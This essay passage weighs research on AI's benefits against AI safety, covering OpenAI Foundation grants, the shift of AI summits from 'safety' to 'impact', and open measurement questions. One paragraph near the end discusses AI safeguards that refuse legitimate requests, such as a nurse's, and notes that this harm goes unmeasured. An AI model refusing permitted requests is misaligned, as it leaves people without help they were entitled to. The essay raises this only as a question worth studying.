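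Weather forecasting is a good example of such a project. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide when to sow. The forecasts helped only farmers who made a better decision because of them. A farmer who would have waited for rain anyway gained nothing, and one who sowed early because of a wrong forecast could have lost the seed.

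O'Keefe thought projects like these were generally beneficial, but wanted something broader. AI for Good usually starts with a technique and a field of use, such as language processing in education. His benefits strategy would start with the aim of increasing wellbeing, then develop a process for choosing among possible uses and improving them. It would give weight to poorer people, since extra income probably does more for them. He thought this approach suited OpenAI particularly well because its mission was to benefit the world with a technology whose abilities were hard to foresee. He did not claim to have solved the problem of balancing several goals.

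Starting from the aim has a clear advantage, because an engineer who starts with a language model will look for problems that involve language, even if a village would gain more from a well. But a strategy that covers every domain still depends on people who know each one. In the earlier ranking of three projects, the malaria tool fell from first place to last once its cheap alternative was known to work well, and a general strategist might never have asked about that alternative.

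O'Keefe also expected that faster or slower progress in AI would not dramatically change the plan at the highest level. That seems right about the aim of increasing wellbeing but less convincing about the means, because in Korinek and Stiglitz's model a government should shift from steering technology to redistributing income as labour loses value.

### Where the money goes

The OpenAI Foundation is now the main test of whether one institution can pursue benefit and safety together. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it planned to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. AI resilience includes biosecurity, model safety, and AI's effects on children. The $1 billion includes early spending towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI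 resilience.

By the autumn of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's website listed three priority programmes: life sciences, resilience, and civil society. Jobs and economic impact was no longer among them, though that work may continue under another heading.

Some recent grants and partnerships give an idea of the scale:

| Purpose | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets for medical research | More than $125 million | OpenAI Foundation |
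| Help for 163 American non-profits to explore AI | $50 million | OpenAI Foundation |
| AI in city public services | $50 million | OpenAI Foundation and Rockefeller Foundation |
| Community-led projects on how people build, govern and use AI | $10 million | Humanity AI |

Mahajan and Trefethen describe one of the data projects, OpenADMET, which will hold blinded competitions to test how well AI predicts what the body does with a drug. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, so better predictions could be very valuable. The competitions will measure capability, but it will take years to learn whether patients get better drugs.

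The grants to non-profits are more flexible. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), recipients may use any company's tools or none. The Rockefeller Foundation partnership asks cities to propose uses of frontier AI, which makes them less likely to find that they need something else, such as more bus drivers. Humanity AI (2026), a funder independent of the laboratories, invites projects that challenge AI as well as those that build it.

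The OpenAI Foundation could spend much more. Its tax filing valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. A billion dollars is 0.6% of the stake. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and may not be able to sell its shares easily.

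Its wealth also gives it a conflict of interest. If a trial found that ChatGPT left pupils worse off, and OpenAI's value fell by 1% as a result, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to spend in a year. *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the foundation as operating independently of the company. That may be true of its daily work, but schools would have more reason to trust the trial if somebody else paid for it.

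These sums are hard to compare with spending on safety. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, but laboratories also employ safety researchers and rarely publish what they spend on them. Biosecurity and research on children could count as either safety or beneficial AI. One practical advantage of a joint institution is that it doesn't have to choose between the two categories.

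### From "safety" to "impact"

Governments have changed the emphasis of their AI summits much faster than anyone has built a field of benefit research.

| Summit | Title | One result or theme |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies made safety commitments |
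| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries backed inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes |
| Geneva, 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Planned themes are human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI |

At the Paris AI summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later.

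Safety clearly became less prominent in the titles and speeches, but it is less clear that research suffered. The British institute continued to test models, and a second full edition of the scientific report on AI safety that began at Bletchley came out in 2026. The new names may also reflect national politics more than the summits themselves, since each host chooses its own theme.

Benefit research gained little when the summits after Seoul gave more time to development, jobs and public services. The summits produced no assessment of AI's benefits comparable to the safety report, and ministers can promise impact without an agreed way to check whether it has occurred. This could change, because a United Nations scientific panel has a mandate to assess opportunities as well as risks.

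Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti confirmed the plan at the AI for Good summit in July 2026, according to the news agency ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that he called for people to be at the centre at the first Global Dialogue on AI governance that month. The government has set aside nearly 6 million francs to organise the summit and put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its strategy, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

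### Questions without an owner

A separate programme would be worth having if it answered questions that existing fields leave open. One such question is which quick tests of a model predict how its users fare months later. Computer scientists build most of the tests, while doctors and educators run most of the trials that measure outcomes for users.

Medicine shows why the connection needs checking. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. A trial then found that patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo. Developers who train a tutor to score well on teaching behaviour could be making a similar mistake. A benefits programme could run the same behavioural tests on every chatbot that enters a trial and check which scores go with better exam results.

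Another open question is how to compare different kinds of benefit. Health economists can compare a cancer drug with a hip operation by estimating how many years of healthy life each adds. They have no equally accepted way to compare either with a tutor or a monsoon forecast. Surveys of life satisfaction might help, but they could miss what a child learns. The comparison should also include options without AI, which an AI company has little reason to fund.

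Nobody is clearly responsible for measuring how safeguards harm the people whose requests are blocked. Safety researchers can measure how often a filter stops an attack, and companies can count refusals, but neither number shows what happened to a nurse who got no answer. Someone would have to follow up with users to find out whether they got the information elsewhere, waited or made a mistake. A safety team needs this information too, because without it the team can't tell whether a stricter filter is worth having.

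It is also unclear how to keep results useful once developers replace the model. Researchers could test design choices that outlast a model, such as whether a tutor gives hints or answers, and repeat part of the trial with each new version to see whether the effect holds.

A network like J-PAL could do this work without a new academic department, given its own staff and funding that doesn't depend on an AI company's share price. It should share trials with safety researchers wherever possible, so that the people who measure what pupils gain from an AI tutor also learn which pupils it harmed.
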